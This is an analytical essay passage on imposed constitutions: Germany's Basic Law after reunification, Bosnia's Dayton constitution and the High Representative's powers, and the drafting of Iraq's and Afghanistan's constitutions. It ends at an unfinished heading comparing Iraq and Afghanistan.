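The Basic Law offered two ways to reunite Germany. Under Article 23, other parts of Germany could join the Federal Republic and come under the existing constitution. Under Article 146, the German people could adopt a new one.

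Chancellor Helmut Kohl and the Christian Democrats in both states wanted East Germany to accede to the Federal Republic because it was quick. Speed mattered because nobody knew how long the Soviet Union would go on agreeing to unification, and thousands of East Germans were moving west every week. Supporters also argued that the Basic Law had worked for forty years, so there was no need to risk reopening it.

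Many of the civil-rights activists who had led the protests of 1989 wanted an assembly and a new constitution instead, as did the Greens and part of the SPD. In April 1990 a working group of the Round Table, where the activists had negotiated with the old regime, drafted a constitution for East Germany with referendums and stronger social rights. Habermas also favored Article 146. He argued that accession would deny citizens in both states a conscious decision to found a republic together, and he feared that pride in the West German currency would take the place of that decision.

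East German voters in effect chose to join West Germany under the Basic Law on March 18, 1990, in the only free parliamentary election East Germany ever held. Kohl's allies, who campaigned for rapid accession, won 48 percent of the vote, while the main alliance of civil-rights groups won 2.9 percent. In August the new parliament voted for accession by 294 to 62. The election came closer to popular consent to a constitution than anything West Germans had done in 1949 or the Japanese in 1946, though it was not a referendum on the Basic Law and many voters were probably thinking more about money than about the constitution.

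The Unification Treaty changed the preamble, which now states that Germans have achieved unity "in free self-determination", as *Germany celebrates 75 years of the Basic Law* (2024) notes. The two governments kept Article 146 in a revised form and left larger reforms for later. A parliamentary commission took these up in 1992 and 1993 but did not propose a new constitution or a referendum.

Some easterners resent how this happened. Hoyer (2024) writes in *Will East Germans ever feel at home* that the country expects them to celebrate an origin story they feel they had no part in. In 1991, 58 percent of people in the east thought of themselves as East Germans and only 38 percent as Germans. In 2009, 65 percent of easterners and 77 percent of westerners were proud of the Basic Law. In 2019, 34 percent of easterners wanted a new constitution, compared with 21 percent of all Germans.

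It is hard to show that the lack of a referendum in 1990 caused easterners' discontent with the Basic Law. West Germans did not vote on it either, but they came to like it during an economic boom, whereas easterners lost their jobs in huge numbers after 1990. Easterners are also more likely than westerners to distrust the federal government and the president, by 18 percentage points in each case, so their discontent is not specific to the constitution. A referendum would probably have passed easily in 1990 and removed one grievance, but most of the gap in opinion between east and west would likely have opened anyway.

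### Why Germany amends its constitution and Japan does not

By April 2023 Germany had amended the Basic Law 67 times, according to the parliamentary weekly Das Parlament. Japan has never amended its constitution.

Both countries rearmed in the 1950s under constitutions that did not provide for an army. Japan's government reinterpreted Article 9 and created the Self-Defense Forces, and seventy years later the Japanese still disagree about whether their constitution allows an army. In West Germany, Adenauer waited until the 1953 election gave his coalition enough votes to amend the Basic Law, which parliament did in 1954 and again in 1956. West Germans argued bitterly about rearmament, but the argument ended with a constitution that allowed an army.

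Germany's constitution is easier for politicians to amend than Japan's. Both require a two-thirds vote in each house, but Germany doesn't require a referendum, and for decades its large parties could reach two-thirds whenever they agreed. German governments also have less freedom to reinterpret the text. Passchier (2017), in *Informal constitutional change*, finds that the government has led the reinterpretation of Japan's Article 9, while the Constitutional Court has led in his German case, on European integration. A German government that wants a looser reading may therefore have to persuade independent judges, which makes an amendment more attractive.

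The Allies' own demands also led to some of the amendments. They had insisted on spelling out the states' rights over taxes and administration, which is partly why at least sixty of the original articles dealt with relations between the federal government and the states, and such detailed rules soon go out of date. Kommers counts about seventeen changes to temporary provisions on matters such as refugees, former Nazis and the status of Berlin. By 1999 Germans had also changed 58 of the original articles and added 41 new ones. If the power to alter a constitution makes it less of an imposition, as Contiades and Fotiadou argue, the Basic Law became less of one over time.

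Article 79 of the Basic Law permanently protects human dignity and the basic structure of the state, including democracy and federalism, from amendment. Kommers calls this "jarringly incoherent" in a constitution that its drafters described as provisional. Germans chose this limit themselves because they feared another Hitler, but it also binds later generations who had no say in it. Replacing the Basic Law under Article 146 may offer a way around the limit, though lawyers disagree about whether even a new constitution could abandon these principles.

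### Support and amendments since 2024

Vorländer and colleagues surveyed 2,989 people in February 2024. Eighty-seven percent of those who grew up in the west said the Basic Law had proved itself, compared with 68 percent of those who grew up in the east. Fifteen percent of all respondents wanted to replace it with a new constitution, and 68 percent opposed doing so. The share who wanted to replace it had been 31 percent in 1991, 26 percent in 2009 and 21 percent in 2019.

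In the 2019 survey, Allensbach's interviewers first reminded people that the Basic Law had come about under the supervision and control of the Western powers, and that some Germans therefore wanted a constitution better suited to their own needs. Even so, 54 percent said they did not need a new one. The 2024 survey left out the reminder, which may account for part of the drop from 21 to 15 percent. Foreign involvement still bothers some Germans, but most do not consider it a reason to replace the Basic Law.

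Opposition to the Basic Law is strongest among people inclined to vote for the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD). Thirty-nine percent of them wanted a new constitution, and only 48 percent were willing to defend the Basic Law against its enemies, compared with 78 percent of all respondents. The AfD came first in all five eastern states in the February 2025 national election.

The other parties have recently used amendments to protect the existing order. In December 2024 they wrote the number of constitutional judges, their twelve-year terms and other rules about the Court into the Basic Law, so that a future government with a simple majority could not change them. They had seen governments in Hungary and Poland take control of constitutional courts.

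In March 2025 parliament loosened the constitutional limit on borrowing, exempting most defense spending and allowing a €500 billion fund for infrastructure. The outgoing Bundestag passed the amendment after the February election but before the new members took their seats. This was legal but awkward under a constitution that gives voters no direct say over amendments. The parties hurried because the AfD and the Left Party would together hold just over a third of the new Bundestag, enough to block any amendment. The center parties could amend the Basic Law by agreeing among themselves for most of its history, but they no longer can.

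## Bosnia: an imposed constitution that lasted without being accepted

Bosnia and Herzegovina has amended its constitution once in almost thirty-one years. Foreign mediators wrote the text to end a war, and voters never approved it. The High Representative, a foreign official, can still impose laws and dismiss elected politicians. The Allies gave up their comparable powers over West Germany in 1955, six years after the Basic Law took effect.

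### A constitution inside a peace agreement

The war of 1992 to 1995 killed about 100,000 people and set Bosnia's three main communities against each other: the mostly Muslim Bosniaks, the mostly Orthodox Serbs and the mostly Catholic Croats. In November 1995 American mediators brought the leaders of the warring sides to an air base near Dayton, Ohio, and kept them there for three weeks until they agreed on a peace. Bosnia's constitution is Annex 4 of that agreement.

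The encyclopedia entry *Constitution of Bosnia and Herzegovina* lists three signatories, Presidents Alija Izetbegović of Bosnia, Franjo Tuđman of Croatia and Slobodan Milošević of Serbia. Two of the three led other countries. Milošević negotiated for the Bosnian Serbs because an international tribunal had indicted their leaders for war crimes. The mediators had worked in English, so the parties needed a separate agreement to establish the Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian texts (United States Institute of Peace, *Peace Agreements Digital Collection*).

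The constitution's final article brought it into force as soon as the presidents signed. Yet in its preamble, in OHR's *Constitution of Bosnia and Herzegovina*, Bosniaks, Croats, Serbs and the country's citizens "hereby determine" its contents. Japan's preamble made a similar claim, but an elected house in Japan had at least debated the draft for a summer and changed parts of it.

The constitution divides Bosnia into two "entities": the Federation, where most Bosniaks and Croats live, and Republika Srpska, where most people are Serbs. The central government handles a short list of matters such as foreign policy, customs and the currency, and the entities keep everything else. The constitution names Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs as "constituent peoples" and reserves offices for them. Voters in the Federation elect a Bosniak and a Croat to the three-member presidency, and voters in Republika Srpska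 elect a Serb. The House of Peoples, one of parliament's two chambers, has five delegates from each people.

A small number of politicians can stop almost anything:

- In the 42-member House of Representatives, 14 members come from Republika Srpska. If ten of them vote against a bill, it fails, however large the majority for it.
- The House of Peoples cannot meet unless at least three delegates from each people attend, so three delegates can close it by staying away.
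- Three delegates of one people can also declare that a bill would destroy that people's "vital interest". It then needs a majority within each of the three groups.
- A member of the presidency can challenge a decision by the other two on similar grounds. Two-thirds of the Republika Srpska assembly, or of the Bosniak or Croat delegates, can then cancel it.

These rules made sense in 1995, when each community feared that the others would outvote it and none was likely to sign a constitution that allowed this. But they also help a party that wants the central state to fail. According to OHR's *69th Report of the High Representative for Implementation of the Peace Agreement* (2026), every bill that the House of Representatives had recently passed was stuck in the House of Peoples, where delegates were using the attendance rule to prevent meetings. They included some that Bosnia must pass before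 it can begin talks on joining the European Union.

The drafters also gave foreigners positions in the new institutions. The president of the European Court of Human Rights chooses three of the nine judges on Bosnia's Constitutional Court, and these three may not be citizens of Bosnia or its neighbors. The International Monetary Fund appointed the first governor of the central bank.

### The Bonn powers

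The Dayton agreement created a High Representative to oversee its civilian provisions and gave him final authority to interpret them, but it did not expressly let him make laws. By 1997 the nationalist parties that had led their communities through the war were blocking most of the new state's business. That December the Peace Implementation Council, a group of governments and organizations that supervises the agreement, met in Bonn and endorsed a much broader reading of his authority. He could now impose laws when local politicians failed to agree and remove officials who obstructed the peace.

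High Representatives have since used these "Bonn powers" more than 900 times, mostly before 2007. They imposed the flag, the design of the banknotes, a citizenship law and the law creating a state court. In 1999 one removed the elected president of Republika Srpska. Another, the British politician Paddy Ashdown, removed about sixty Bosnian Serb officials on a single day in June 2004. The officials had no effective way to appeal.

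In 2003, Gerald Knaus and Felix Martin, analysts who had worked in the region, compared the High Representative's office to British rule in India. A common criticism is that the office spares local politicians the need to compromise. Suppose a Bosniak party and a Serb party could both accept the same law on border police, but rivals would call either one a traitor at the next election if it voted for the law. If both refuse, the High Representative imposes the law, and both parties get the border police force while denouncing the foreign official who created it.

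Defenders of the High Representative's powers answer that some parties did not want a border police force, or any other working state institution, on any terms. If the High Representative had waited for them to agree, the state might not have survived.

Defenders of the Bonn powers seem right about the first decade, when Bosnia lacked even a common license plate. The later years are harder to interpret. High Representatives used the powers much less after 2006, but Bosnian politicians did not compromise more. Over the past 25 years they have passed the state budget on time only five times, most recently in December 2016. If the powers were the main obstacle to compromise, one would expect some improvement.

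But the office never closed, so politicians could still hope that it would step in. They have argued for years over state property, the land and buildings that different levels of government claim, and OHR reports renewed calls this year for the High Representative to settle the dispute himself. Critics of his powers would expect this, and Cuban factions once looked to Washington in much the same way. A 2022 decision by Christian Schmidt, the German politician who then held the post, may have had a similar effect. It guaranteed temporary financing when parliament passes no budget, which keeps the state running but also reduces the pressure to pass one on time.

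Some imposed decisions have clearly helped. In July 2025 Schmidt ordered funding for machines to check voters' identities and count ballots. The finance minister, who belonged to the main Bosnian Serb party, refused to release the money, so in February 2026 Schmidt authorized the minister's deputy to sign instead. In October the European Union praised the use of the new equipment in that month's general elections (EEAS's *EU Statement* (2026)).

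### Sejdić and Finci

Dervo Sejdić is Roma and Jakob Finci is Jewish. Both were well-known public figures, but neither could run for the presidency or sit in the House of Peoples, because the constitution reserves every seat for Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs and refers to everyone else as "Others".

In December 2009 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that these exclusions were discriminatory. The court accepted that the drafters had been trying to end a brutal war, which required the consent of the three peoples fighting it. But it found that by 2009 Bosnia could share power among them without barring other citizens from office. In 2016 it also ruled for Ilijaz Pilav, a Bosniak living in Republika Srpska, who could not run for the presidency because that entity's seat is reserved for a Serb.

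The constitution's provisions conflicted from the start. Article II applies the European Convention on Human Rights directly, gives it priority over all other law and forbids discrimination on the basis of national origin, while Articles IV and V reserve offices by ethnicity.

Since Bosnians did not write the constitution, the best argument for its legitimacy is that its content is just. Ending the war counts heavily in its favor, but the judgment weakens that argument because a constitution that bars Jews and Roma from the presidency is harder to defend as just, especially once the emergency that excused the rule is over.

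Seventeen years later, Bosnia still has not carried out the judgment, although few politicians openly defend the exclusion. The government of Republika Srpska told the UN Security Council that it supported limited changes to comply with the Strasbourg rulings, if everyone agreed to them (*RS’s 25th Report to the UN Security Council*).

The difficulty is mostly in the Federation. The simplest reform would remove the ethnic requirements for the presidency seats. Republika Srpska would probably still elect a Serb, but Bosniaks outnumber Croats in the Federation by about three to one and could choose both of its members. Croat parties complain that this already happens, because Željko Komšić won the Croat seat four times with many Bosniak votes. The main Croat party, the HDZ, wants any reform to ensure that Croats choose the Croat member. Bosniak parties object that this would divide voters even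 more by ethnicity. Sejdić and Finci are still waiting for reform because Bosniak and Croat parties disagree about how to elect the Croat member.

### One failed reform and one amendment

An amendment to Bosnia's constitution must pass the House of Peoples, where vetoes can block it, although the amendment rule otherwise looks easier than Japan's. The rule requires a decision of parliament, including two-thirds of those present and voting in the House of Representatives, but no referendum.

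A package of constitutional amendments nearly passed in April 2006. With American help, the main parties had agreed to strengthen the central government and to replace the three directly elected members of the presidency with a president and two vice-presidents elected by parliament. The House of Representatives voted 26 to 16 in favor, two votes short of the required two-thirds. Some Croat members thought the package did too little for Croats. Haris Silajdžić, a Bosniak leader, opposed it because it kept the entities' vetoes, and he feared that a partial reform would make them permanent. His opposition did not prevent him from winning the Bosniak seat on the presidency that October.

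The only successful amendment, in 2009, gave constitutional protection to Brčko, a disputed northeastern district that international arbitrators had placed under its own government. It also gave the district access to the Constitutional Court, but it did not change how the three peoples share power. By Contiades and Fotiadou's test, Bosnia's constitution remains almost as imposed as it was in 1995, because Bosnians have barely been able to alter it.

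### The conviction of Milorad Dodik

Milorad Dodik, who has dominated politics in Republika Srpska for about two decades, has often threatened to take it out of Bosnia. In 2023 the entity's assembly passed laws to stop applying the Constitutional Court's rulings and stop publishing the High Representative's decisions. Schmidt, the High Representative, annulled the laws and changed the criminal code to make it an offense to defy his decisions. Dodik, then the entity's president, signed the laws anyway.

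On February 26, 2025, the state court sentenced him to a year in prison and banned him from political office for six years, according to the monitoring group Security Council Report (2026). He later paid a fine instead of going to prison, but he lost the presidency. The case showed that a Bosnian court could remove the most powerful politician who defied the country's constitution. It also gave his supporters an obvious grievance, because the foreign official he disobeyed had made that disobedience a crime.

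Republika Srpska first responded with laws against the state's courts and police. In October 2025 its assembly repealed several laws that had challenged the constitutional order and appointed an acting president. Siniša Karan, an ally of Dodik, narrowly won the early election to replace Dodik after officials annulled the results at 136 polling stations because of fraud and repeated the vote there.

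Dodik's party, the SNSD, did well again in the general elections of October 4, 2026. He claimed a "vast majority" even though he was banned from office (Euronews' *Serb nationalist Milorad Dodik credits 'vast majority' to Trump, Putin* (2026)). Early counts gave SNSD candidates 55 percent for the Serb seat on the presidency and 52 percent for president of Republika Srpska, but gave the party only 39 percent for the entity's assembly (Federalna's *SNSD i njihovi pojedinačni kandidati pobjednici izbora u RS* (2026)). Darijana Filipović of the HDZ won the Croat seat (Oslobođenje's *Izbori u Bosni i Hercegovini* (2026)). Nationalist parties did well across the country, on a low turnout (RFE/RL's *Nationalist Parties, Dodik Dominate Bosnian Election Amid Low Turnout*).

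These results are only indirect evidence of what people think of the constitution. Some SNSD voters may mainly want to keep public-sector jobs, which Schmidt's report describes as a source of the ruling parties' power. The party also officially supports Dayton. In its latest report to the Security Council, Republika Srpska (2026) professes "staunch support" for the constitutional order of 1995 and accuses the High Representative of wrecking it by ruling by decree.

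Schmidt praises the same text. He writes that the system could work well enough if politicians wanted it to, and he dismisses calls for a new constitution as excuses for not applying this one. But the Bosnian Serb leaders use "original Dayton" to mean a much looser union, without the state institutions Bosnia has built since 1995. Schmidt adds that they signed a lobbying contract indicating that independence is their ultimate goal.

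He had long fought with these leaders, so his account of their motives needs some caution, and their conduct is better evidence. Republika Srpska refuses to appoint its judges to the Constitutional Court and disregards many of the court's rulings. It accepts the parts of the constitution that protect its autonomy, but not the court's authority to interpret the rest. The other two communities' leaders do not fully accept the bargain either. Bosniak politicians have tended to want a stronger state with fewer ethnic vetoes, and Croat politicians have tended to want more guarantees for Croats.

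### An office without a permanent holder

Schmidt resigned in May 2026, citing "huge and unexpected" pressure from Washington. BSS's *US diplomat named acting Bosnia top envoy* (2026) reports that the United States wanted an Italian diplomat to succeed him, while Britain and Germany supported a French one. The Peace Implementation Council's board could not agree, so Schmidt's American deputy, Louis Crishock, became acting High Representative on July 1. The board aimed to choose a successor by July 14 but missed that date too (Federalna's *Ambasadori UO PIC-a*, 2026). In mid-November the chairman of Bosnia's presidency was still discussing the choice with the French president, according to Sarajevo Times' *Becirovic met with Macron, discussed the Election of a new High Representative* (2026).

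The larger argument is about closing the office. Russia and China never recognized Schmidt and want the office closed. Washington supports keeping the post for now but wants the next High Representative to hand power to Bosnian institutions. The EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, said in July that the EU also wanted the office to close eventually (Dnevnik.ba's *Europa i Amerika žele zatvaranje OHR-a* (2026)). Britain still supports a High Representative with full powers (Radio Slobodna Evropa's *Ambasada Velike Britanije*). In October Christopher Geidt, a member of the British House of Lords, proposed appointing one last High Representative with a single task and a firm deadline (Klix.ba's *Britanski lord predlaže kako zatvoriti OHR* (2026)). Carl Bildt, the first High Representative, backed the plan.

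Closing the Office of the High Representative would be the first real test of whether the constitution can last without an outside enforcer. It may already be self-enforcing, if each community would rather keep Dayton than risk a new fight over the whole settlement. But its survival so far is weak evidence of this, because the High Representative and foreign peacekeepers (under NATO until 2004 and the EU since) have been there throughout.

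Western governments have traditionally tied the office's closure to five objectives and two conditions, as Security Council Report's *May 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) explains. One objective is to settle the dispute over state property. The Bosnian leaders who want the office abolished or weakened are Serbs and Croats, yet in the past year parties from Republika Srpska and the HDZ rejected a bill that would have made the central state the owner of this property. They had their own objections to the bill, but they may also expect that if they wait long enough, Washington will close the office without insisting on the conditions.

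## Iraq and Afghanistan: two attempts to repeat the postwar success

Three weeks before American troops invaded Iraq in March 2003, President George W. Bush told a Washington audience that the United States had rebuilt defeated countries before. After the Second World War, he said, "we did not leave behind occupying armies, we left constitutions and parliaments" (The White House, *President Discusses the Future of Iraq*, 2003). He said that many people had once wrongly thought Japanese and German culture incapable of sustaining democracy, and that those who now doubted Iraq could sustain it were also wrong.

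Bush was right that skeptics had underestimated Japan and Germany, but his account of the occupations was misleading because both lasted for years. Before the war, the historian John Dower warned that the comparison would fail for another reason. Japan had declared war on the Allies and then surrendered, whereas he expected people in Iraq and much of the world to challenge the legitimacy of an American occupation. Later in 2003, Bush said in London that much of the work in Iraq was going faster than it had in Germany and Japan. Dower answered in *Remaking History* that more than 180 American soldiers had died in the first six months and that nobody seemed to be in charge.

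The Americans had also prepared less. In 1943, two years before the war ended, the US government was already training future administrators for Japan and Germany at Yale and the University of Virginia. Sixty years later, an American division reached Baghdad with no orders about what to do next. Katz (2004) describes both cases in *Gun Barrel Democracy?* but thinks planning was the smaller problem. Japan and Germany had some beginnings of constitutional government before the war, and he doubts that Iraq or Afghanistan had anything similar to build on.

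### Sistani's demand for elected drafters

Saddam Hussein's government had favored Sunni Arabs, who make up about a fifth of Iraq's population. Most Iraqis are Shia Arabs. The Kurds in the north had largely governed themselves since 1991. After the invasion, the American-led Coalition Provisional Authority (CPA) ran the country and planned to appoint a committee of Iraqis to write a constitution. Morrow writes in *Deconstituting Mesopotamia* that the Americans feared elected drafters would be Islamists friendly to Iran.

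Grand Ayatollah Ali al-Sistani, the leading Shia cleric in Iraq, rejected this plan in June 2003. He ruled that the occupiers had no authority to choose the drafters, and that Iraqis had to elect an assembly to write the constitution and then vote on the result. The CPA next proposed a complicated system of caucuses, whose members it would have appointed indirectly, and Sistani rejected that too.

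*Counterinsurgency and Constitutional Design* (Sitaraman 2008) describes a dilemma for the Coalition Provisional Authority (CPA) in Iraq. An elected assembly might not do what the Americans wanted, but voters might reject a constitution written by anyone else. The CPA gave in and accepted an elected assembly. Sistani could appeal to the Iraqi public against the occupier, whereas in Japan the occupier, MacArthur, had threatened to bypass the cabinet and appeal to the public himself.

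### The interim law of 2004

On March 8, 2004, the Governing Council, a group of Iraqis appointed by the CPA, signed an interim constitution to serve until an elected assembly could write a permanent one. This Transitional Administrative Law required elections by the end of January 2005, a draft of the permanent constitution by August 15 and a referendum by October 15.

The political theorist Andrew Arato thought that an interim constitution could have been useful. His *Interim Imposition* (2004) describes how Hungary and South Africa used one to leave authoritarian rule in two stages. Unelected groups first negotiate temporary rules, and an elected body then writes the permanent text under them. Without a mandate from voters, the early negotiators have to earn trust by including every major faction, letting the public follow the talks and respecting the law. The temporary rules should also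 be fairly easy to change, so that people can correct mistakes before making anything permanent.

Iraq's interim law did badly by these standards. The Governing Council left out Arab nationalists, the more radical Shia and many Sunni religious groups. It worked in secret, and the public could not see the final draft until the signing. When five Shia members threatened not to sign, the CPA made clear that refusing would make them responsible for prolonging the occupation. Nobody could amend the law before the elections, and any later amendment would need approval from three-quarters of the assembly and all three members of a presidency council.

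The most troublesome rule was a late concession to the Kurds. If two-thirds of the voters in any three of Iraq's eighteen provinces rejected the permanent constitution, it would fail, even if most Iraqis had voted for it. Arato estimated that three small provinces might contain only 10 or 11 percent of voters, in which case about 7 percent of voters could defeat a constitution that everyone else supported. After a rejection, Iraqis would elect a new assembly to draft another constitution while the interim law stayed in force, so a group that preferred the interim law could keep it by rejecting every replacement.

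Arato thinks the Americans also failed to learn from their own precedents. Freely elected state parliaments had given West Germany's drafters their authority. In Japan, MacArthur had kept the emperor and preserved legal continuity. The drafters of Iraq's interim law had neither an electoral mandate nor the support of a respected old institution.

Katz was more favorable and thought the interim law took more account of Iraqi society than he had expected. But he was judging its content, while Arato mainly objected to who wrote it and how, so they may both be right.

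Arato expected one of two bad outcomes. Either the interim prime minister, Ayad Allawi, would control the elections to keep power, or a Shia majority would throw out the interim law. But Allawi lost office after the January 2005 elections, and the new assembly mostly followed the interim law. Arato was right, however, that the elections would leave Sunni Arabs badly underrepresented.

### The rushed drafting of 2005

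Most Sunni Arab leaders boycotted the January election to protest the occupation, and insurgents threatened people who wanted to vote. The electoral law, which UN advisers had recommended, treated the whole country as one district, so provinces with low turnout lost seats to provinces with high turnout. Sunni Arabs won 17 of the 275 seats, although about 55 would have matched their share of the population. The main Kurdish list, which drew on a similar number of potential voters, won 75.

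The interim law allowed six and a half months for drafting, but politicians spent the first three forming a government. The assembly's drafting committee had no chairman until May 23. It agreed to add fifteen unelected Sunni Arabs, who attended their first meeting on July 8. Less than a week later they received draft sections that already settled most questions except the powers of the regions. On July 19 gunmen, presumably Sunni insurgents, murdered one of the new members.

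The assembly could have had another six months if it had asked by August 1. The committee's chairman wanted an extension, as did several senior Kurdish and Shia negotiators. But the American ambassador, Zalmay Khalilzad, told party leaders how important it was to finish on time, and the assembly did not ask. Morrow, who worked with the drafters for the United States Institute of Peace, writes that many people assumed the Bush administration wanted a success to show American voters. Crisis Group's *Iraq* (2005) pointed out that Washington had demanded both a consensus and strict adherence to the timetable, and Washington chose the timetable when it could not have both.

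On August 8 a few Kurdish and Shia party leaders took over from the committee. This group, which committee members called "the kitchen", met in private compounds and sometimes at the American embassy. Khalilzad was almost always there, but the Sunni committee members were seldom invited. So few Arab nationalists took part that much of the discussion was in Farsi, the language of Iran.

The private talks among party leaders over Iraq's 2005 constitution gave the Kurds and the largest Shia party most of what they wanted. The Kurds kept their autonomy, and other provinces gained the right to form regions of their own. The central government got a short list of exclusive powers, and regional law prevailed on most other matters. Many Sunni Arabs feared that the Kurds and a new Shia region in the south would control the oil and leave the Sunnis between them with a weak central state.

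The Americans did not get the constitution they wanted either, though they had controlled the schedule much more successfully than the content. On August 10 a UN adviser, Nicholas Haysom, circulated a plan for Baghdad and the regions to manage oil together. Kurdish and Shia negotiators accepted it, but the American embassy objected because it did not put Baghdad in control. The final text was even further from the embassy's position, since it implicitly left future oil fields to the regions.

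This constitution is therefore best described as one that Shia and Kurdish leaders imposed on Sunni Arabs, with the help of an American deadline. Bavarians had a similar complaint against other Germans in 1949, but they had taken part in the drafting from the start, and there was no insurgency for them to join.

Morrow believes more time would have produced a better result, because some Sunni lawyers and politicians were starting to see how self-government could benefit them. This is plausible but hard to prove. In UN interviews that July, nearly all the Sunni Arabs questioned expected federalism to divide Iraq or cause a civil war. Morrow concedes that the Sunni Arabs and the main Shia party might never have agreed. Still, the Iraqis closest to the talks wanted to keep trying, and a few more months of talks would have done little harm compared with the war that followed.

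### The referendum and the three-province rule

Iraqis voted on October 15, 2005. The Independent's *Iraqis approve new constitution* reports that 78.59 percent voted yes and 21.41 percent no. The provinces were much further apart, as figures from Morrow (2005), in *Iraq's Constitutional Process II*, and Electoral Geography's *Iraq. Legislative Election 2005 (December)* show:

| Province | Main population | Voted no | Reached the two-thirds needed for a veto? |
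|---|---|---|---|
| Anbar | Sunni Arab | 96.96% | Yes |
| Salahaddin | Sunni Arab | 81.75% | Yes |
| Nineveh | Mixed, with many Sunni Arabs | 55.01% | No |
| Diyala | Mixed | 48.73% | No |
| Baghdad | Mixed | 22.3% | No |
| Babil | Mostly Shia Arab | 5.4% | No |
| Arbil | Kurdish | 0.6% | No |

Two provinces had rejected the constitution by the required margin, and it would have failed if the no vote in Nineveh had been 12 percentage points higher. The Kurds had asked for this veto to protect themselves from Arab nationalists, but Sunni Arabs nearly used it to defeat a text that suited the Kurds well.

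The assembly had been worried enough to try changing the rule two weeks before the vote. Under the new interpretation, a veto would have required two-thirds of all registered voters in a province, including those who stayed at home. The assembly backed down after the UN objected. Shortly before the referendum, the Iraqi Islamic Party, a moderate Sunni group, agreed to support the constitution in return for a promise that the next parliament would review it. The party's support may have kept the "no" vote in Nineveh below two-thirds.

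Some Sunni politicians believed that officials had altered the Nineveh count. With more than 90 percent of polling stations counted, IPS reported early figures of 326,000 votes for the constitution and 90,000 against, a no vote of about 22 percent. The final no vote was 55 percent. Such a large change makes the early count look unreliable, but officials trying to save the constitution would not be expected to raise the no vote. According to JURIST's *Final referendum results show Iraq constitution approved* (2005), the electoral commission found no fraud that would have affected the result.

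Iraqis voted directly on the whole text of their constitution, which neither the Japanese nor the West Germans had done. But the referendum also showed Sunni Arabs how isolated they were. In a divided country, a referendum can be poor evidence of acceptance because the people who most need persuading may be outvoted.

### How little the text copied

Elkins and colleagues scored how similar the rights in Iraq's constitution were to those in others, as they had for Japan's. Of the 191 constitutions in force in 2005, the American one ranked 176th in similarity to Iraq's. Its similarity score was −0.49, below the average of −0.35 for all pairs of constitutions in their data. Fourteen of the twenty constitutions most similar to Iraq's came from Africa, the Middle East and Central Asia.

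Iraqis clearly did not copy the American list of rights. But the American constitution is old and lacks many of the social and economic rights in newer ones, so it would probably rank low in similarity to most constitutions written in 2005. The comparison of rights also omits federalism and oil, the subjects of the hardest bargaining.

### The Afghan constitution of 2004

Afghanistan got its new constitution before Iraq did. American-backed forces drove the Taliban, the Islamist movement that had ruled most of the country, from Kabul in November 2001. Leaders of four other Afghan groups then met near Bonn, Germany, under UN supervision; the Taliban were not invited. Their agreement of December 5 made Hamid Karzai the head of an interim government, restored most of the 1964 constitution except for its provisions on the monarchy, and set a timetable for writing a new one. One of the four groups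 had preferred another leader, but American and UN diplomats favored Karzai.

A commission held public consultations in 2003 without showing people its draft. Early versions had both a president and a prime minister. Karzai and his allies removed the prime minister before the government published the text that November.

In December, 502 delegates met in Kabul as a *loya jirga*, a traditional grand assembly, to debate the draft. This was an advantage over Iraq, which Arato notes had no assembly with traditional authority. Many delegates from the Tajik, Uzbek and Hazara minorities wanted a stronger parliament because they expected the president to be a Pashtun, like Karzai, from the largest ethnic group. Karzai said he would not run under a parliamentary system. The United States also preferred a strong president, partly because it wanted one reliable partner.

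At one point nearly half the delegates refused to vote. Khalilzad, then ambassador in Kabul, who would push the Iraqis to meet their deadline the following year, helped the UN envoy Lakhdar Brahimi negotiate a compromise. The minorities won concessions on language rights, but the presidency stayed strong. The delegates approved the constitution on January 4, 2004 by standing up, and there was no referendum.

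The Afghan president appointed the ministers, the Supreme Court judges and the governor of every province, though parliament had to confirm some of these choices. A candidate who narrowly lost could therefore end up with almost no power, so losers had strong reasons to dispute the count. After the 2014 election the American secretary of state, John Kerry, persuaded the two leading candidates to share power. They promised an assembly to consider creating the office of prime minister, but it never met. After the next election both men held inaugurations on the same day in March 2020. They reached another deal two months later, after the United States had announced a $1 billion cut in aid.

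By then foreign grants paid for about three-quarters of Afghan public spending. In February 2020 the United States agreed with the Taliban to withdraw its troops, without including the Afghan government in the talks. The Taliban entered Kabul on August 15, 2021, as the withdrawal ended, and President Ashraf Ghani fled the same day. The Taliban set the constitution aside and have ruled by decree since.

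Many Afghans had liked at least some of what they lost. In the Asia Foundation's 2019 survey, 65 percent were satisfied with the way democracy worked, and 85 percent said they had no sympathy for the Taliban. Interviewers could not reach some dangerous areas, and people satisfied with democracy did not necessarily support the constitution. But a lack of public support alone can hardly explain how quickly the government collapsed. Soldiers and local leaders who disliked the Taliban still surrendered once they thought everyone else would. Elkins and colleagues think a constitution has to solve this kind of coordination problem.

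### Tokyo and Baghdad

The United States led both occupations, so Elkins and colleagues look for the difference between Japan and Iraq mainly in the countries themselves.

Defeat affected Japan and Iraq differently. Many Japanese had fought for an emperor they considered divine, and when he lost the war and renounced his divinity, they were left without a ruling ideology. Liberal ideas could fill some of that gap. Most Iraqis had no such loyalty to Saddam and were glad to see him go, but religious and ethnic movements were ready to replace him. This implies that rebuilding a country can be easier after a popular dictatorship than after an unpopular one, provided the defeat is complete.

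Japan also had a strong state. Its governments had spent the decades after 1868 building a national bureaucracy and borrowing foreign institutions, so borrowing again made sense to people. Many Iraqis, by contrast, associated occupation with resistance. But Sitaraman notes that Saddam's Iraq did have a functioning state until the invasion and the dismantling of the old regime destroyed it. The occupiers were therefore partly responsible for Iraq's weakness in 2005, whereas they inherited much of the problem in Afghanistan, which had often lacked a central authority.

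Ethnic division is the most obvious difference. Elkins and colleagues find that constitutions tend not to last as long in divided countries, though they mention India as an exception. They also warn against assuming that Japan was naturally unified. If its nineteenth-century reformers had failed, Japanese people might still identify mainly with their home regions.

Oil gave Iraqis something to fight over and let a group hope to live well without an agreement. Japan had no comparable resource and depended on the victors. The Iraqi drafters postponed deciding how to divide oil revenue until after an election that Shia parties were sure to win, which gave Sunni Arabs little reason to trust the bargain.

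Secrecy is the least convincing item on the list. In Japan it allowed the cabinet to present an American draft as its own. The Americans and their Iraqi partners were also secretive, both in 2004 and in the "kitchen" meetings, but Iraqis could read about the American role in the news, and the secrecy gave the excluded Sunni Arabs another grievance. If secrecy helped in Japan, it was because censors made it effective and the people it excluded were not already fighting the government.

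### Why Iraq's constitution outlasted Afghanistan's

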